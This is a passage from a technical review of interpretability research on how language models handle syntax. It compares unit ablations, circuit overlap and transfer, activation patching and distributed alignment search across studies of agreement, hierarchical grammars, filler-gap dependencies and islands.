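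The loss varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, but DeepSeek lost only 0.76, and the other four lost between 3.92 and 5.54. Across phenomena, the correlation between the consistency of the units and the loss was weak and not significant (*r* = 0.16), so a set of units can reliably indicate a phenomenon even if the model doesn't depend much on those units.

The size of the effect also depends on how many units the researchers remove and what they put in their place:

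| Units removed | Replacement | Loss with selected units | Loss with random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |
| 1% | Average activation | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

Removing a random 5% of the units does nearly as much harm as removing the selected 5%, probably because it damages the model in general. The last row is more troubling for the main result. Replacing units with their average value is usually gentler than setting them to zero, but here it more than tripled the loss from removing random units and left a gap of only about 2 points between selected and random units. In five of the seven models, the average is so close to zero that the two tests hardly differ, so the change presumably comes mostly from Gemma and GPT-2 XL. Gemma also has the largest ablation effect.

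Kryvosheieva and colleagues read activations only at the last token and did not vary this choice. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", number matters most around "are". Their method would miss a unit that was active there but inactive by the end of the sentence, so pooling activations across the sentence differently might pick out different units.

They also measured each loss on the phenomenon used to find the units. This shows that the units matter for that phenomenon, but it cannot show whether the model keeps its other abilities, as the modular account predicts it would.

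### Which phenomena share units

After finding a set of units for each phenomenon, Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared all 2,211 pairs of sets. The highest overlap was 86%, between two tests of determiner-noun agreement that differ only in whether the noun or the determiner changes. Other pairs shared few units or none. For example, the overlap between one test of agreement and one of question formation was 0.05%. For some of the 12 categories, the next table shows how much phenomena overlap with others in the same category and with phenomena in other categories.

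| Category | Example of an error | Overlap within category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | "these book" | 68.91% | 10.10% |
| Subject-verb agreement | "the keys is" | 40.29% | 9.47% |
| Anaphor agreement | "the girl saw themselves" | 23.10% | 7.78% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | "knew that many waiters find" | 13.18% | 5.16% |
| Irregular forms | "the forgot book" | 4.32% | 5.65% |
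| Quantifiers | "there is every book" | 2.14% | 3.02% |

No unit in any model belonged to all 67 sets. The most widely shared one, in Gemma, belonged to 52. This is evidence against a single set of units that handles all of syntax, but a modular account could instead assign a separate component to each rule. The important result for that account is that the agreement categories share units with one another. Subject-verb agreement shares 23.17% of its units with the other two kinds of agreement and 6.78% with phenomena outside agreement. The figures are 22.05% and 8.23% for determiner-noun agreement, and 15.26% and 5.72% for anaphor agreement.

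The category averages are based on very different amounts of evidence. Determiner-noun agreement has eight phenomena that differ only in small ways, such as whether an adjective comes before the noun, so high overlap among them is not surprising. Anaphor agreement and irregular forms have only two phenomena each, so each average comes from a single pair. Low overlap among irregular forms would also fit both accounts, since the words-and-rules theory expects speakers to store irregular forms one by one.

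Agreement units may respond to words as well as to grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. Because this is lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, they conclude that the agreement units are primarily syntactic. But it is higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. If the agreement units carried only grammatical information, they should overlap less with the units that respond to a changed word than with the units for other grammatical phenomena.

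A finer search that examined the outputs of attention and MLP blocks separately found that agreement relies mainly on MLP units, while filler-gap dependencies and negative polarity items rely more on attention. Kryvosheieva and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks handle mostly local relations and attention handles distant ones, which would fit the way attention moves information between positions. The units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were mostly in the last layers, and those for filler-gap dependencies were mostly in the first.

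### Agreement in other languages

The same team repeated the work in Russian and Chinese with Gemma. The units were consistent in both languages, with an average overlap between halves of 66% for Russian and 82% for Chinese. As in English, the different kinds of agreement in Russian shared more units with each other (22% to 26%) than with other phenomena.

The Chinese result is weaker. Pairs of phenomena within anaphor number agreement shared 31.82% of their units, but the three kinds of agreement shared only 0.54% to 2.53% with one another (chance overlap would be 1%). One of these is agreement between a noun and its classifier, a word that Chinese requires after numerals and that depends on features such as the noun's shape or whether it refers to something living. Although linguists call this agreement, it has little in common with matching a plural verb to a plural subject, and the overlap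 in Gemma's units seems to reflect that difference more than the shared name.

English and Russian shared 9.99% of their agreement units, and English and Chinese shared 2.22%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether similar languages share more units by examining subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 71.84% of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. For 57 of the languages, they could use a database of syntactic features to calculate how similar the grammars are. Across 1,586 pairs of languages, those with more similar grammars tended to share more units (Spearman correlation 0.46).

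A component that handled number agreement regardless of the words involved could serve Tamil and Breton as well as Czech. Sharing that rises with similarity is closer to the usage-based prediction that patterns share a component to the extent that they resemble one another. But languages with similar grammars often also have related words, a common script and common ancestors. Serbo-Croatian and Czech, for example, are both Slavic. The correlation therefore cannot show that grammatical similarity causes the sharing.

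### Rules about phrases and rules about positions

Another test of generality is whether a model uses separate parts for rules that human languages have and rules that they lack. Grammatical rules are hierarchical, meaning that they refer to phrases, which nest inside one another. For example, "a" comes before its noun wherever the noun phrase appears. No known language has a linear rule such as "put the negative word fifth in the sentence", which depends only on counting words. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) compares the two kinds of rule, following an experiment on people by Musso and colleagues.

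They wrote nine hierarchical and nine linear grammars, divided equally among English, Italian and Japanese, with 1,106 pairs of sentences for each. One hierarchical grammar allows "a woman reads a chapter" but not "a woman reads chapter a". One linear grammar requires "doesn't" to be the fifth word, so it allows "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" but not "a woman reads a chapter doesn't". Another reverses the whole sentence. Each prompt contained ten sentences labeled "Yes" or "No" and an eleventh for the model to label. The six models they tested were more accurate on the hierarchical grammars in English and Italian.

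To find the responsible neurons, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues estimated how much the answer would change if each neuron took the value it had on the other sentence of the pair. Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so they used an approximation:

effect ≈ (activation on other sentence − activation on this sentence) × gradient.

The gradient measures how fast the score difference between "Yes" and "No" changes with the neuron's activation. They again kept the top 1%, but ranked neurons by estimated influence on the answer, whereas the *t*-statistic measures how reliably a neuron's activation differs.

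In all three languages, hierarchical grammars shared significantly more neurons with one another than with linear grammars. Linear grammars shared few neurons with one another unless they used the same rule, as when English and Italian both reversed the sentence. A model probably handles each linear rule separately rather than using a general mechanism for counting positions.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues combined the neurons from all the hierarchical grammars into one set and those from the linear grammars into another, trimmed to the same size. They then ablated each set by replacing each neuron's activation with its average. Removing the hierarchical set harmed hierarchical judgments more than removing the linear set did, and removing the linear set harmed linear judgments more. The ablations of BLiMP units did not test for this kind of selective damage. The pattern appeared in Mistral,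 both Llama 3.1 models and the larger Qwen 2 model, but not in Llama 2 or the smallest Qwen, and it held only sometimes in Japanese. The researchers suggest that specialisation may increase with model size and the amount of training text.

The hierarchical sentences resemble ordinary text and the linear ones do not, so the "hierarchical" neurons might simply respond to familiar language. To check, the researchers replaced every word in the English grammars with an invented one, always using the same replacement for the same word. The models' accuracy fell closer to chance, but the neurons for hierarchical nonsense still overlapped strongly with those for hierarchical English. Removing the neurons for hierarchical English also lowered accuracy on the nonsense sentences, with a larger drop on the hierarchical ones. These words were not in the models' training data, so the neurons cannot depend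 entirely on stored experience of particular words. In people, by contrast, the brain's language areas respond less to nonsense sentences than to real ones.

The result may be weaker evidence about hierarchy than the name of the grammars suggests. Every incorrect sentence in the hierarchical grammars comes from swapping the last two words of a correct one. A component that detected "chapter a" would succeed on statements, passives and subordinate clauses without representing how their phrases fit together. The reversal grammar provides a partial check because it counts as linear but its errors also come from swapping the last two words. Overlap between linear and hierarchical grammars was generally low, so the shared type of error is unlikely to explain everything. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also caution that asking a model for a yes-or-no judgment may make it attend to grammaticality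 in a way that ordinary prediction does not.

### From units to circuits

The methods so far identify units but don't show how those units work together. A circuit is a subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) uses circuits to investigate whether grammar and word knowledge occupy a part of the model separate from reasoning and facts.

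They prefer circuits because they distrust some of the evidence from localization. Certain neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a method that looks for differences in activation may pick them for their size alone. Removing these neurons severely damages a model, whatever their function. Setting activations to zero also puts a model into states that never occur in normal use. Finally, if performance drops when a unit is removed, the model needs that unit, but the researchers may not have found all the units involved.

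The objection about large activations applies less to Kryvosheieva and colleagues than to some earlier work, because the *t*-statistic accounts for a unit's variability and they found almost no overlap in their control with random labels. The objection to replacing activations with zeros is more serious for them, because the results for random units changed substantially when they used averages instead.

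To find a circuit for subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues began with pairs of inputs such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They scored the model by the probability it gave to plural verbs minus the probability it gave to singular ones. They then estimated how much each connection affects that score, kept the connections with the largest effects, and ran the first input again. Every connection outside the proposed circuit carried the activation it would have had on the second input. If the circuit is good, the model still prefers "are", even though most of it is behaving as if the subject were "key". The measure of success is faithfulness:

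*F* = (*m*_C − *m*_∅) / (*m* − *m*_∅).

Here *m* is the full model's score on the first input, *m*_∅ is its score when all activations come from the second input, and *m*_C is its score with only the circuit intact. If *m* is 0.6, *m*_∅ is −0.6 and *m*_C is 0.42, then *F* is 1.02 / 1.2, or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues enlarged each circuit until *F* reached 0.85.

The study covered five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and ten tasks. Five of the tasks are "formal", meaning that they require correct linguistic form: subject-verb agreement, matching "she" or "he" to a name or noun, choosing between "ever" and "never", forming the plural of an invented noun, and completing phrases such as "Roses are a type of". The other five are "functional" and include keeping track of which object is in which box, comparing years and naming capitals. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement used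 0.71% of a model's connections, and the one for remembering the colours of objects used 3.00%.

Intersection over union measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. Nearly all of these values are higher than chance, but they do not reveal a distinct region for grammar. Much of the overlap came from MLP blocks, all of which appeared in every circuit. Removing this common core at least halved the size of the circuits, but the median overlap between tasks only fell from 0.11 to 0.10.

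Hanna and colleagues' results are compatible with the finding that agreement phenomena share units, once both are put on the same scale. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared sets of equal size and reported the share of one set that is also in the other. If that share is *p*, intersection over union is *p* / (2 − *p*). The 23% that subject-verb agreement shares with the other kinds of agreement becomes about 0.13, slightly less than Hanna and colleagues' median for formal tasks. The 69% among determiner-noun phenomena becomes about 0.53, but Hanna and colleagues had no group of tasks as similar as these. Their closest tasks, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, had an overlap of 0.43. The comparison is only approximate because the units and the levels of chance also differ.

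Hanna and colleagues also kept the circuit for one task intact and measured its faithfulness on another. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks, but only 0.01 for formal circuits on functional tasks and 0.05 for functional circuits on formal tasks. When they grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into the same group. The pattern was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from single neurons. With whole components, the circuits for agreement and for "ever" also did fairly well on pronouns and invented plurals.

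They take the better transfer to suggest that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, although some tasks may not need all of them. The result is modest for connections, since a faithfulness of 0.11 means that a borrowed circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's ability. Circuits for functional tasks transferred to one another at least as well, with a median of 0.14, so the result is not specific to grammar.

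Whether grammatical rules use only a few parts of the model depends here on the unit of measurement. The circuits take up 1% to 3% of the model when measured in connections, but about a quarter when measured in whole attention heads and MLP blocks, because including a component for one important connection also includes all its other connections.

### Why overlap and transfer can disagree

Circuits in a much simpler system can share many parts and still fail at each other's tasks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols. Given "A B C D", for example, "copy" returns the same string, "reverse" returns "D C B A", "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols to give "D B C A", and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end to give "B C D A". These operations are not grammatical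 rules, but the researchers know exactly how the operations relate to one another.

For each operation, they trained a mask that decides which activations to keep and which to replace with an average. The training rewarded masks that reproduced the full model's output while keeping as few activations as possible. They tested the method on transformers whose weights they had set so that the correct circuit was known, and it recovered every neuron in that circuit.

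The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more than most pairs did, with an intersection over union of 0.36 to 0.42 rather than 0.20 to 0.30. Yet they did worse on each other's tasks than many circuits that overlapped less. Transfer sometimes worked in only one direction. The circuits for repeating a string and for swapping its ends could both copy, but the copy circuit could do neither of their tasks. The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten, and most of it was contained in the others.

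Mondorf and colleagues also found that faithfulness scores can overstate how well a circuit transfers to another task. The copy circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for faithfulness on the swap task. The swap task turns "A B C D" into "D B C A", so copying the input still gets the two middle symbols right. When the researchers counted only the positions where the two tasks require different symbols, the score fell to 0.01.

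Overlap counts every shared part equally, while transfer depends on what the parts do. If two circuits of 100 connections each share 20, their intersection over union is 20 / 180, or 0.11, the same as the median between tasks in Hanna and colleagues' study. One circuit may do well on the other's task if those 20 connections carry most of the effect in both tasks, but it will fail if they only pass along general information about the input. Two circuits that share 90 connections can also fail to transfer if one of the remaining 10 determines the final output.

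Size also affects the two measures differently. The agreement circuit has 0.71% of the connections and the colours circuit has 3.00%, so their intersection over union could not exceed 0.71 / 3.00, or about 0.24, even if the first lay entirely inside the second. Yet a large circuit that contains a small one might still perform the small one's task perfectly.

Hanna and colleagues regard transfer as a valid measure of similarity because it accounts for how important each part is. They acknowledge, however, that a circuit can score well without containing everything the model uses for the task if it happens to leave out components that work against the correct answer. Mondorf and colleagues found noticeably different circuits when they replaced activations with zeros instead of averages, even when both circuits reproduced the behaviour well, so a model need not have one unique circuit for a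 task.

Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could perform "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, but the two combined got 78% of cases right. The model might therefore build operations from reusable parts, as a modular account would suggest. However, combining the circuits for swap and reverse reduced accuracy on reversing from 96% to 45%. If the circuits were independent modules, adding one should not have reduced the other's accuracy so much.

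### What overlap leaves out about frequency

None of these comparisons tests whether a component depends on how often a word appeared in the training data. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units using all the sentences for a phenomenon together, and Hanna and colleagues found one circuit per task. If the agreement units worked half as strongly for a rare noun like "heron" as for a common one like "dog", they would still distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They could also overlap with the units for determiner-noun agreement just as much as if they treated both nouns alike.

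The usage-based account can also readily explain why units are shared. "These dogs" and "the dogs run" contain the same plural noun, so a model that learned both patterns from examples might well store them in overlapping units without having a general rule for agreement.

A more direct test would select the units using common nouns and then measure their effect on sentences with rare ones. The experiment with invented words comes closest, because it shows that some neurons contribute even when the words are new. But the models were less accurate on those sentences. The shared neurons may have worked less well with unfamiliar words, or earlier processing may not have passed them the information required, as Wei and colleagues found for rare verbs in BERT.

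## Transplanting internal states from one construction to another

A model can use the same attention heads for two constructions but pass different information through them. To check whether the information matches, researchers copy part of the model's internal state from one sentence into another and see how the prediction changes. If a state copied from a question makes the model treat a cleft as though it had a gap, the model must represent gaps compatibly in both constructions.

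Most of these experiments use filler-gap dependencies, because these dependencies occur in constructions that look very different on the surface, such as "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate".

### Activation patching

The experiments use pairs of unfinished sentences such as these:

- Base sentence: "I know that the man liked"
- Source sentence: "I know who the man liked"

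In the base sentence, "liked" still needs an object, so a good model predicts a word such as "him". In the source sentence, "who" is already the object, so the sentence can end and the model should predict a full stop.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on the base sentence with its activation on the source sentence. A researcher runs the model on the source sentence and saves, for example, the output of one attention head at "liked". She then runs the model on the base sentence, replaces the head's output at "liked" with the saved one, and lets the later layers continue. If the model now gives the full stop a higher probability than "him", the head's output at "liked" carries information about the filler.

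This method needs no training, but it swaps everything in the component's activation, and "who" and "that" differ in more than the gap. For example, "who" also indicates that the missing object is a person.

### Learning a direction to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to swap only the relevant information. In its one-dimensional form, it learns a single direction in activation space and changes the base activation only along that direction:

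new activation = **b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**) **a**.

Here **b** is the activation on the base sentence, **s** is the activation at the same place on the source sentence, and **a** is the learned direction, a unit vector. The dot product **b**·**a** measures how far **b** extends along **a**.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with **b** = (1, 3), **s** = (5, 2) and **a** = (0.6, 0.8). Then **b**·**a** is 3.0 and **s**·**a** is 4.6, so the new activation is (1, 3) + 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.96, 4.28). Its component along **a** is now 4.6, the same as the source sentence's, and its component at right angles to **a** is unchanged. Activation patching would have replaced (1, 3) with (5, 2).

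To find **a**, researchers start from a random direction, apply the swap to a set of training pairs, and adjust **a** to make the source sentence's continuation more probable. The quantity they minimise is

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₛ | **b**, **s**),

where *y*ₛ is the continuation that fits the source sentence. The model's own weights stay frozen. Because the training rewards any direction that changes the output, DAS can find one that the model does not ordinarily use, so its results mean little without controls.

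### The log-odds effect

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, introduced the usual measure of how much such a swap changes the prediction. If *y*_b is the continuation that fits the base sentence, *p* is its probability before the swap and *p*′ its probability afterwards, then

log-odds effect = log [ *p*(*y*_b) / *p*(*y*ₛ) × *p*′(*y*ₛ) / *p*′(*y*_b) ].

Suppose the model gives "him" a probability of 0.20 and the full stop 0.02. After the swap, "him" has 0.05 and the full stop 0.15. The effect is log(10 × 3), or 3.4. An effect of 0 means that the swap did not change the balance between the two continuations.

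The size of the effect depends partly on how strongly the model already prefers each continuation. Suppose that on the source sentence the model gives the full stop 0.40 and "him" 0.01. A swap that made the model behave exactly as it does on the source sentence would then have an effect of log (10 × 40), or 6.0. The swap in the example has a little over half that effect. A trained direction can produce an effect larger than this value, but the value is still useful for comparison, and it differs from one construction to another.

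### Transfer between seven constructions

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used DAS to test whether a direction learned on some constructions works on others. They built matched sentences for seven constructions. The last column of the table shows how often each construction occurs in 16,622 English sentences from the web, which they later used to study frequency.

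| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him | 308 (with the next row) |
| Embedded question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him | 308 (with the previous row) |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him | 82 |
| Restrictive relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him | 504 |
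| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy | 20 |
| Pseudocleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy | 6 |

They also included two controls without a filler-gap dependency. One is subject-verb agreement across a similar distance, as in "The boy that the man liked is". The other contrasts verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, as in "some man ran" and "that boy liked". This second control has the same possible continuations as many of the filler-gap sentences, so it can reveal a direction that merely makes full stops more likely.

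Boguraev and colleagues studied three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained a direction after every layer, at each position from the filler onwards. In the main experiment, they trained each direction on all the constructions except one and tested it on the one they had left out. At every position in the single-clause sentences, the directions affected the filler-gap constructions, including those left out of training, significantly more than they affected either control. The pattern was the same in all three models.

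Transfer was weaker when the missing object changed from a person to a thing, as in "I know what the man built". Boguraev and colleagues fitted a regression to the largest effect across layers for Pythia 1.4B, and its coefficients imply these average log-odds effects:

| Test sentences | Swap at the filler | Swap at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Construction left out, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
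| Construction in training, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Construction left out, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, moving to a new construction reduces the effect by less than 1, which is not significant, while changing animacy reduces it by about 4. The learned direction therefore transfers better between constructions than between animate and inanimate objects. Linguists do not usually distinguish "who" from "what" when they explain filler-gap dependencies, so the modular account would not predict the larger drop for animacy.

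Boguraev and colleagues compare the result to the "lexical boost" in people, who are more likely to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered if a word is repeated too. But the change in animacy replaces "who" with "what", "liked" with "built" and the predicted pronoun "him" with "it". Any of these changes could weaken the transfer, so the result shows that the learned directions are sensitive to words, but not which words matter.

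### Transfer across a clause boundary

A filler can also belong to a verb in a later clause, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Boguraev and colleagues reasoned that if syntax were purely modular, directions learned on single clauses should also work in both clauses of these longer sentences.

The directions transferred only in part. They worked at "who", "the" and "nurse", where the text does not yet show that a second clause is coming. The effect dropped at "said", stayed low at the start of the second clause, then gradually recovered and was again clearly above the controls at "liked". Boguraev and colleagues conclude that transfer between main and embedded clauses is not strong.

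This is weaker evidence against a module than it may seem. At "liked" in a single clause, the model has to use the filler, but at "said" it has to keep the filler for later. A shared mechanism could well represent the filler differently in these two cases, much as the number units that Lakretz and colleagues found in an LSTM store a subject's number at one point and release it at another. The modular account would predict the recovery at the final verb, where the model has to do the same thing in both kinds of sentence.

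In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) retested transfer between the constructions without DAS. They worried that the controls were too easy. A direction could transfer between two constructions because both end in the same word. The agreement control would not rule this out, because it ends in "is" or "are" and shares almost no continuations with the filler-gap sentences.

They trained Pythia 1.4B further for a few small steps on a single ungrammatical sentence, such as "I know who the man liked him". They then measured how far the mistake spread to other sentences, whose continuations always differed from the one in training. To remove effects of general similarity, they subtracted the spread to matched sentences without a gap.

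The mistake spread more to other filler-gap constructions than to the matched sentences, by 0.90 on the log-odds scale. With the spread to the matched sentences subtracted, the average spread was 0.77 when the missing objects differed in animacy, 1.36 when both were people, and 1.04 when both were things. It was 0.69 when only one sentence had an extra clause, 1.36 when both did, and 1.12 when neither did. In the untrained model, all these values were close to zero.

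Rozner and Shain used Boguraev and colleagues' sentences, so any quirk in the templates could affect both studies. But Rozner and Shain's method does not train a direction, so DAS alone cannot explain the shared representation or its dependence on animacy. Transfer across clauses is weaker but not blocked, at about half the strength of transfer within the same type of sentence.

### Does frequency determine which construction lends its mechanism?

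Boguraev and colleagues also trained a direction on each construction separately and tested it on all the others. They divided each result by the direction's effect on its own construction, so a value of 1 means the direction works as well on the new construction as on the original. They then counted how many other constructions each one transferred to, and how many transferred to it, at a range of thresholds.

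Transfer was stronger into rarer constructions and slightly stronger from frequent ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions appear often enough in training for the model to develop robust mechanisms for them, which it then reuses for similar but rarer constructions. If so, constructions share components, but how often each is used determines which ones shape those components.

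The evidence for this is weak. It is a correlation over seven constructions with only five different counts, and two of the constructions occur just six times. The counts also come from a small collection of web text rather than Pythia's training data, where the proportions may differ.

Two constructions do not follow the pattern. Topicalization is rare but receives little transfer, and relative clauses are the most common construction but send little. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how these constructions differ from the others. Topicalization is the only one they classify as having a full phrase as its filler, and relative clauses are the only ones inside a noun phrase. A regression did show more transfer between constructions that match in the type of filler, in word order, in the phrase that contains the construction, or in the reason for moving the filler to the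 front. But the researchers offered these explanations after seeing the results. Apart from the two embedded questions, every construction has a different combination of the four features, so the researchers could have found a distinguishing feature for almost any exception.

The measure may also favour certain receiving constructions. Boguraev and colleagues divided each effect by its size on the source construction, not by the largest effect expected on the receiving construction. If Pythia gives some continuations of a pseudocleft much higher probability than others, for example, any useful direction will produce a large log-odds effect there, whether or not pseudoclefts are rare.

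### Attention heads shared between constructions

A model may represent two constructions with the same direction in the residual stream but use different attention heads to produce it in each. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) therefore patches individual attention heads and MLP blocks in three Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models. It covers the same seven filler-gap constructions and eight environments for negative polarity items such as "any". It draws words from a vocabulary of 4,275 and varies the continuations so that a component cannot score well by promoting one particular word.

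In Pythia 1B, three of the 128 attention heads stood out for their large effects at the verb in all the filler-gap constructions. Two are in layer 7 and one is in layer 9, counting from zero. The results suggest that MLP blocks in the early layers process the filler, the middle-layer heads move information about it to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn that information into a prediction. A control task about capital cities showed a different pattern. The same three heads also had large effects in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions.

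The larger Pythia models and both Gemma models also used a shared mechanism across filler-gap constructions, though in Gemma the effects were larger for relative clauses than for the other constructions. In Pythia 1B, the constructions converged on the shared mechanism at different speeds during training.

The modular account predicts this result, in which the same few heads serve every construction. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found an average overlap of only 13% between the units for different filler-gap phenomena, but neither result rules out the other. They recorded units in the residual stream at the last token of the sentence, whereas the three heads act at the verb. Their test sentences also covered a wider range of filler-gap phenomena.

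Kumon and Yanaka also tested whether the heads matter on sentences other than their own. They multiplied the heads' activations by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and measured accuracy on BLiMP. Factors above 1 improved or maintained accuracy on all the filler-gap phenomena, including types of gap they had not used to find the heads.

Accuracy also rose on other phenomena, including islands, quantifiers, negative polarity items and pronouns that refer back to a noun. For subject-verb agreement, it rose only where another phrase separated the subject from the verb. Amplifying the corresponding heads in a Gemma 3 model by 1.5 raised its accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9% on HANS, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. This gain is small, and guessing gives 50%.

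Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads capture structural dependencies more generally. The heads are therefore probably not localised in the strict sense of having only one function. The BLiMP test amplified only these three heads, so it does not show whether amplifying others would help as much.

### Negative polarity items

The eight environments for negative polarity items had no common mechanism. They included negation ("No student"), conditionals ("if"), superlatives ("the fastest kid") and questions. After negation, some of the important attention outputs were in earlier layers than in the other environments. Conditionals and superlatives each relied most on different attention and MLP blocks at the final word.

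To measure these effects, Kumon and Yanaka had to change the log-odds formula. "Some" is often grammatical whether or not "any" is, so comparing the two words would be a poor test of the rule. They instead compared the probability of "any" or "ever" in one sentence with its probability in the other. The sizes of these effects therefore can't be compared directly with those for fillers and gaps, but their locations can.

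How much this counts against the modular account depends on whether a single rule governs polarity items. An early theory held that in all these environments, a statement about a larger set implies the same statement about a smaller one. For example, "No student left" implies "No tall student left". Later linguists objected that questions lack this property but still allow "any", and that different polarity items need different environments. If the theory is wrong, even a perfectly modular model might have several components for polarity items.

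The result is also hard to explain with a simple usage-based account. "Any" and "ever" appear in all eight polarity environments, whereas the filler-gap sentences have more varied continuations. If shared words were enough to produce shared components, the polarity environments should have had at least as much in common as the filler-gap constructions. A usage-based linguist could reply that the polarity environments themselves use very different words, while "who" appears in five of the seven filler-gap constructions.

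### How the two methods handle new words

Kumon and Yanaka then repeated the tests with DAS to see whether the directions it found generalised. For each construction, they trained on 200 examples and tested on two sets of 50. One set used the training vocabulary, and the other used entirely different words and a different sentence template.

Activation patching gave similar results on both sets. DAS results fluctuated, and directions that worked with the training vocabulary did not generalise to the new vocabulary. Changing the learning rate and the length of training made little difference.

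The two methods also gave different results for how much each layer contributes. For the outputs of whole attention blocks, DAS showed smaller effects than patching even with familiar words, especially in the early and middle layers. A researcher with only the DAS results would have concluded that the later layers contribute more than the earlier ones. The DAS results were closer to the patching results when Kumon and Yanaka applied DAS to individual heads, though its effects were still smaller on new words and it slightly overestimated the contribution of the later layers.

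This complicates the animacy result. When a DAS direction works less well on "what the man built" than on "who the man liked", the model may represent the two differently, or the direction may be fitted to the words in its training examples. Rozner and Shain's retest shows that some of the difference comes from the model. But the drop of about 4 at the verb is probably not a good measure of the model's contribution, because the method that produced it is also sensitive to vocabulary.

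### Islands and the words that block a gap

A filler-gap dependency can fail because of the phrase that contains the gap. Linguists call such a phrase an island, because the filler cannot move out of it. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong because "what" belongs to only one of the two joined verb phrases. Yet people accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which has the same basic structure. The linguist Cedric Boeckx has described theories of islands as perhaps the strongest case for a mental module for language, so the dependence of islands on particular words matters to both the fixed-module and training-data accounts.

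Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, used ratings that Fergus and colleagues had collected from 442 people for 46 joined verb phrases of this kind. They adapted 33 of the phrases and tested 25 language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. To measure how strongly a model links the filler to the gap, they calculated a licensing score from surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a word's probability:

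licensing = [S(object | what) − S(object | that)] − [S(gap | what) − S(gap | that)].

The score is high if "what" makes an object after the verb more surprising and a gap less surprising. Its correlation with human ratings across the phrases ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, depending on the model.

Boguraev and Mahowald then examined the small models GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B. They used DAS to learn directions from ordinary embedded questions such as "I saw what she got" and applied these directions to the joined phrases. The directions had larger effects on phrases with higher licensing scores. They conclude that the models process these sentences with the ordinary filler-gap mechanism, and that islands block it to varying degrees.

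Part of this correlation comes from how the measures are defined. If a swap makes the model behave exactly as it does on the source sentence, the log-odds effect equals the licensing score. In the earlier example with "him" and the full stop, both would be 6.0. Phrases with low licensing scores therefore leave less room for a large effect, whatever mechanism the model uses. The stronger evidence for a shared mechanism is that directions from ordinary questions work on the acceptable phrases at all.

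In a further experiment, Boguraev and Mahowald looked for what causes the blocking. They chose eight phrases that people and models find acceptable and eight that they don't. They used six of each to learn directions that made the model treat an unacceptable phrase as acceptable. The directions also worked on the four held-out phrases, and the positions of all 33 phrases along them correlated with the licensing scores. A single direction can therefore represent degrees of blocking, even though the training used only the extremes.

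In GPT-2, these directions had strong effects from the first verb phrase onwards, before the model reached the verb with the gap. In the other two models, the effects were weak until the final position. The early effects are plausible because the first verb phrase already contains good clues. A simple classifier using standard word vectors correctly sorted all 16 phrases from their first verb phrases, and 75% of them from the first verb alone.

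Boguraev and Mahowald projected 100,000 short passages from old books onto one of GPT-2's directions to see what it responds to. Sequences of actions such as "crept up and stolen" fell at the acceptable end, along with phrases like "sat down to make". Lists such as "meat and bread" fell at the other end. So GPT-2 may represent "and" differently when it joins connected actions and when it joins separate items. They caution that the direction could instead reflect simpler differences, such as whether the first verb takes an object.

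If their interpretation is right, GPT-2 has a general mechanism for fillers and gaps, and the words in the sentence affect how it is applied. The modular account allows words to influence whether a rule applies, but it has more trouble explaining a rule that applies to a degree.

### Transfer between languages

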